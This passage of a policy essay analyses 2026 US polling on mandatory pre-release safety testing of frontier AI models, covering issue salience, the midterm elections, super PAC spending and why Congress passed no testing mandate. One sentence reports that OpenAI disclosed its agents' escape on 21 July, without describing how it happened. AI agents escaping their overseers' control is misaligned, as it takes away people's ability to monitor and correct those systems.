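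Specialists are about as divided as everyone else on who should run the tests. More than half of the experts Pew surveyed lacked confidence in the government, and more than half lacked confidence in companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies and draws on the independence rules for financial auditors. OpenAI's blueprint gives a federal office the leading role, while Amodei would accept either an agency or a licensed private body. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, found that they had high trust in international organisations and trusted the military much less than the American public did. It also found that 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority.

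Evaluators who are both independent and competent can be hard to find, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Evaluators embedded in the companies would learn a great deal about the models, but they might also adopt the companies' views.

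Existing rules mostly leave testing to the developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions it covered. Few were binding, and self-assessment was the most common form. Only two of the binding provisions, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law, required the model's developer to evaluate it.

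## Whether support for testing affects votes and laws

In a June 2026 AIPI poll, 71% of likely voters supported a bill to make AI companies test their most powerful models before release. In September the White House settled for voluntary assessments, and by early December Congress had passed no testing mandate. Politicians can safely ignore a majority whose members don't base their votes on the issue, so a large majority doesn't necessarily put much pressure on them.

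Intensity and salience are better guides to whether public support affects votes and laws. Intensity is how strongly a person holds an opinion, and salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. They don't always go together. For example, someone can strongly oppose changing the clocks twice a year but never choose a candidate because of it.

### How strongly people support testing

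In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 53% of adults strongly supported independent review before deployment. A rule requiring companies to disclose their test results had strong support from 55% and strong opposition from 3%.

Strong supporters of disclosure outnumbered strong opponents by about 18 to one. Even on the government's power to block a risky system, only 6% were strongly opposed. Public opinion on testing therefore probably does not fit the pattern in which a popular law fails because a small group hates it while the majority is lukewarm. If intense opposition has held back a mandate, it came from companies or officials rather than ordinary voters.

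Strong support for disclosure was highest among adults aged 65 and over, at 63%, compared with 47% among adults under 30. Older Americans are also more likely to vote in midterm elections, so strong support may be slightly more common among voters than among all adults.

However, respondents can say they "strongly" support a bill without having to act on it, and the share who say so depends on how the poll describes the bill. Given the sponsors' one-sided descriptions of SB 1047, 54% to 55% of respondents strongly supported it, while 28% supported it at all when given the Chamber of Commerce's.

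Intensity of opinion also can't explain why some AI issues reach election campaigns and others don't. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reports a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Although slightly more (53%) strongly supported independent review, data centres rather than safety tests became the most prominent AI issue of the 2026 campaign.

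### How much AI matters to voters

Polls that ask about AI by itself make it look like a leading issue. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent, according to Balara. Questions that make people choose between issues are a harder test, because a respondent who calls AI regulation urgent can call ten other things urgent in the same interview.

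In May, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts to choose Congress's top priority from a list of 23 issues. AI was the first choice of 1%, or about 15 people, and the first or second choice of 2% (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). Because AI was on the list, these voters passed over it because they thought other issues mattered more, not because they had forgotten it.

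Open-ended questions test voters' interest in AI in a different way, because nobody mentions AI before the respondent answers. In July, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI is not among them. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters to name the most important issue in their own words. The economy got 28%, Iran, foreign policy and war together got 24%, politics got 15%, and everything else got about a third.

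The share of voters choosing the economy also falls when they have to name an issue themselves. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, but only 29% named an economic issue in Pew's open-ended question.

| Question | AI | Economy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the issue by itself | 77% extremely or very urgent | 84% very important | Balara (AI); Hartig (economy) |
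| Choose the top two priorities from a list | 2% | 30% inflation, 14% jobs and the economy | Navigator Research |
| Choose the top priority from a list | 1% | 16% inflation, 7% jobs and the economy | Navigator Research |
| Name one issue in your own words | Below 4% | 29% | Daniller and colleagues |

The economy's share in the open-ended question was about a third of its share in the rating question (29 ÷ 84 ≈ 0.35). At the same ratio, about 27% of voters would have named AI (0.35 × 77), or 14% counting only those who called AI regulation extremely urgent, but fewer than 4% did. The calculation is rough because the scales and pollsters differ, but the question format alone can't explain a gap this wide.

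All of these low figures for AI come from before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on 21 July. AI may have become more salient afterwards, but it did not overtake the older issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Gallup found in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, healthcare and AI.

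An issue that ranks low can still affect elections. Abortion got the same result as AI on Navigator's list, with 1% choosing it first and 2% choosing it first or second, yet few people would say that abortion has no influence on American voting. One difference is that voters know what the parties stand for on abortion. In Pew's July survey, 24% of adults agreed with neither party on abortion, compared with 51% on AI. AI had the highest "neither" share of the 12 policy areas, ahead of the budget deficit at 33%.

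### Turning support into votes

A voter can't vote for testing unless one candidate supports it, the other doesn't, and the voter knows which is which. The AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 suggests that these conditions are rarely met. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party was better at handling AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

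In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Opponents could try to use that against his party, but the figure may have little to do with AI. Pew found in July that 64% disapproved of his performance as president, so many people probably rated his handling of AI the same way they rated his presidency as a whole.

Simple arithmetic shows how few votes the issue could move. When a voter switches from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by two votes, so

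change in margin = 2 × share of voters who switch

If the 1% who put AI first in Navigator's survey all switched to the same candidate, the margin would move by 2 percentage points. More realistically, perhaps half of them care mainly about safety, and half of those would otherwise have voted for the other side. Then a quarter of 1% would switch and the margin would move by half a point, or 1,500 votes in a district where 300,000 people vote. That could decide a very close race but almost no others. Voters who rank AI lower could also switch if they were torn between the candidates, so the margin could move by more than 2 points.

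Advocates have tried to show that the issue matters where elections are close. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts in January 2026 and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. It found 81% support for guardrails in both polls. In the Senate poll, 55% of respondents were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its potential growth.

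These are large samples of the voters both parties most want to win over. But support for guardrails in these places was about the same as the 78% AIPI found nationally in June. When four in five voters agree, both candidates can endorse guardrails and neither gains an advantage. The poll would be evidence of electoral pressure if it had also shown that voters would desert a candidate who opposed guardrails.

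Whether lawmakers face pressure to support new laws depends on the issue's salience to voters, which a question about support doesn't measure. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a government-designed safety test, and too quickly took this as a sign that the pressure would increase.

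### Testing compared with data centres and jobs

One poll, commissioned by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, asked about votes as well as opinions. It surveyed 866 likely voters in the California district of Jay Obernolte, one of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors. The group's *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) gives the share who opposed each of three policies and the share who would be less likely to support a candidate who backed it.

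| Policy | Oppose it | Less likely to support a candidate who backs it | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening state laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 43% | 0.77 |
| Weakening state laws on chatbot safety | 58% | 53% | 0.91 |
| Speeding up data centre permits by bypassing local input | 60% | 56% | 0.93 |

Voters disliked the three policies about equally, but fewer said that the one on catastrophic risk would count against a candidate. This is the clearest sign in any of these polls that the concerns behind safety testing affect votes less than other AI issues do. However, the poll covered only one district, and the sponsor's wording was slanted. Because the slant applied to all three questions, it is less of a problem for the comparison than for the percentages. It is also easy for voters to say they are "less likely" to support a candidate, and many of them would presumably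 have stayed with their party.

Data centres are easier to campaign on than safety testing. Voters can see them and may blame them for higher electricity bills, and local officials often have to approve them, whereas a successful safety test produces no visible event. Claims Journal attributed the backlash against data centres to a surge in electricity prices and reported that opposition to a new local data centre rose from 65% to 72% between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. It named data centres and fear of job losses, rather than testing, as the concerns that had helped make AI a key issue in the midterms.

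Pennsylvania's debate was about data centres, utility costs and jobs, and candidates campaigned accordingly. In one of the state's most competitive House districts, the Democrat Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement about big companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*).

The issues overlap for voters, however. In the AP-NORC poll, adults were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Many of AIPI's respondents stopped preferring a ban on local data centres when the alternative came with safety, security and job protections. Some of the anger at data centres may therefore be a demand for rules on AI. A candidate could try to direct that demand towards testing, but a legislature could instead ease most of the anger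 by lowering electricity bills.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger over data centres had helped them and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

The exit polls are consistent with this but don't prove it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most voters who opposed having a data centre in their community backed Democrats, and the article concludes that this opposition helped Democratic candidates.

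That pattern could appear even if data centres changed nobody's vote. In a hypothetical electorate split evenly between the parties, 90% of Democratic voters and 60% of Republican voters might oppose a local data centre. Then 60% of the opponents (90 ÷ 150) would vote Democratic, because Democrats are more likely to oppose it. Most Republicans also opposed data centres and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so for them at least, party loyalty usually outweighed that opposition.

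The economy is more likely to be the main cause. CBS News (2026) found that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats for the House, as did those who said their finances had worsened over two years.

Campaign spending is even harder to interpret. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates, spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. White attributes $170 million of the total to crypto, so AI groups spent only about $80 million.

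In the most expensive defeat, the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, and he won. Neither his victory nor exit polls show what Ohioans thought about testing AI models, though advocates might count the victory as support for AI guardrails because Ohio was one of the eight states in AIPI's Senate poll. Exit polls from CBS News (2026) found that opponents of data centres voted for Brown, but he also led heavily among voters who rated the economy badly.

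AI groups did badly too. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Public First, which supports AI regulation, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First has an interest in that interpretation, and Democrats took both chambers that year, so many Republicans in close races would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

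White shows that a win rate can also overstate a group's influence. A spokesman for Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC, said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, about what tossing a coin would produce. The high overall rate reflects Fairshake's choice of safe candidates.

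The most useful evidence from the campaign may be how the AI groups behaved. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October they were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. People with a lot of money at stake had apparently concluded that AI's unpopularity could make them lose races. But they were reacting to hostility to AI in general, which a candidate can exploit without mentioning safety tests.

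### Why policy has not followed opinion

Lawmakers have been able to ignore the polls safely, and the best-supported explanation is that the issue is a low priority for voters. Lawmakers don't expect voters to punish them over it. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The staff were right about prices, but they may have underestimated how much data centres matter to voters.

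But low salience can't be the whole explanation. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, although AI is unlikely to have been a leading issue for most voters there either. When voters aren't paying attention to an issue, politicians are freer to choose what to do, and the preferences of officials and organised groups count for more.

Lobbying is one way such groups could have prevailed. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and AI groups could benefit from the same fear. Such a threat may work even if the groups spend no money, so its effect is hard to measure. The companies also have direct access to the president. Trump announced the voluntary accord in September after a nearly two-hour White House lunch with industry leaders, according to Claims Journal. This access doesn't prove influence, and the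 industry's leaders did not all take the same position. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests, but Anthropic still signed the voluntary accord.

Fear of losing to China explains the White House's choice more directly, because Trump has given it as his reason for resisting a slowdown. That may not be his real reason, and Claims Journal notes that AI is central to his economic agenda as a source of investment and jobs. Either way, he wasn't following public opinion, since voters in the Fox News poll preferred careful development over racing China by four to one.

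Disagreement about the design of a law explains Congress's behavior better than the White House's. A president can pick one design, but a bill needs a majority to agree on who does the testing, which powers the law grants and how it treats state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act, for instance, lacks Obernolte's formal support. The public is also divided over who should oversee AI, but most people would let the federal government block a risky system, so disagreement among voters seems to be less of an obstacle than disagreement among lawmakers.

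Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 will change some of this, but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and could veto a testing bill. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. In AIPI's June survey, 72% of Republicans supported the testing bill. But their representatives also know that most Republicans who opposed data centres, a more prominent issue, still voted for the party's candidates in November.
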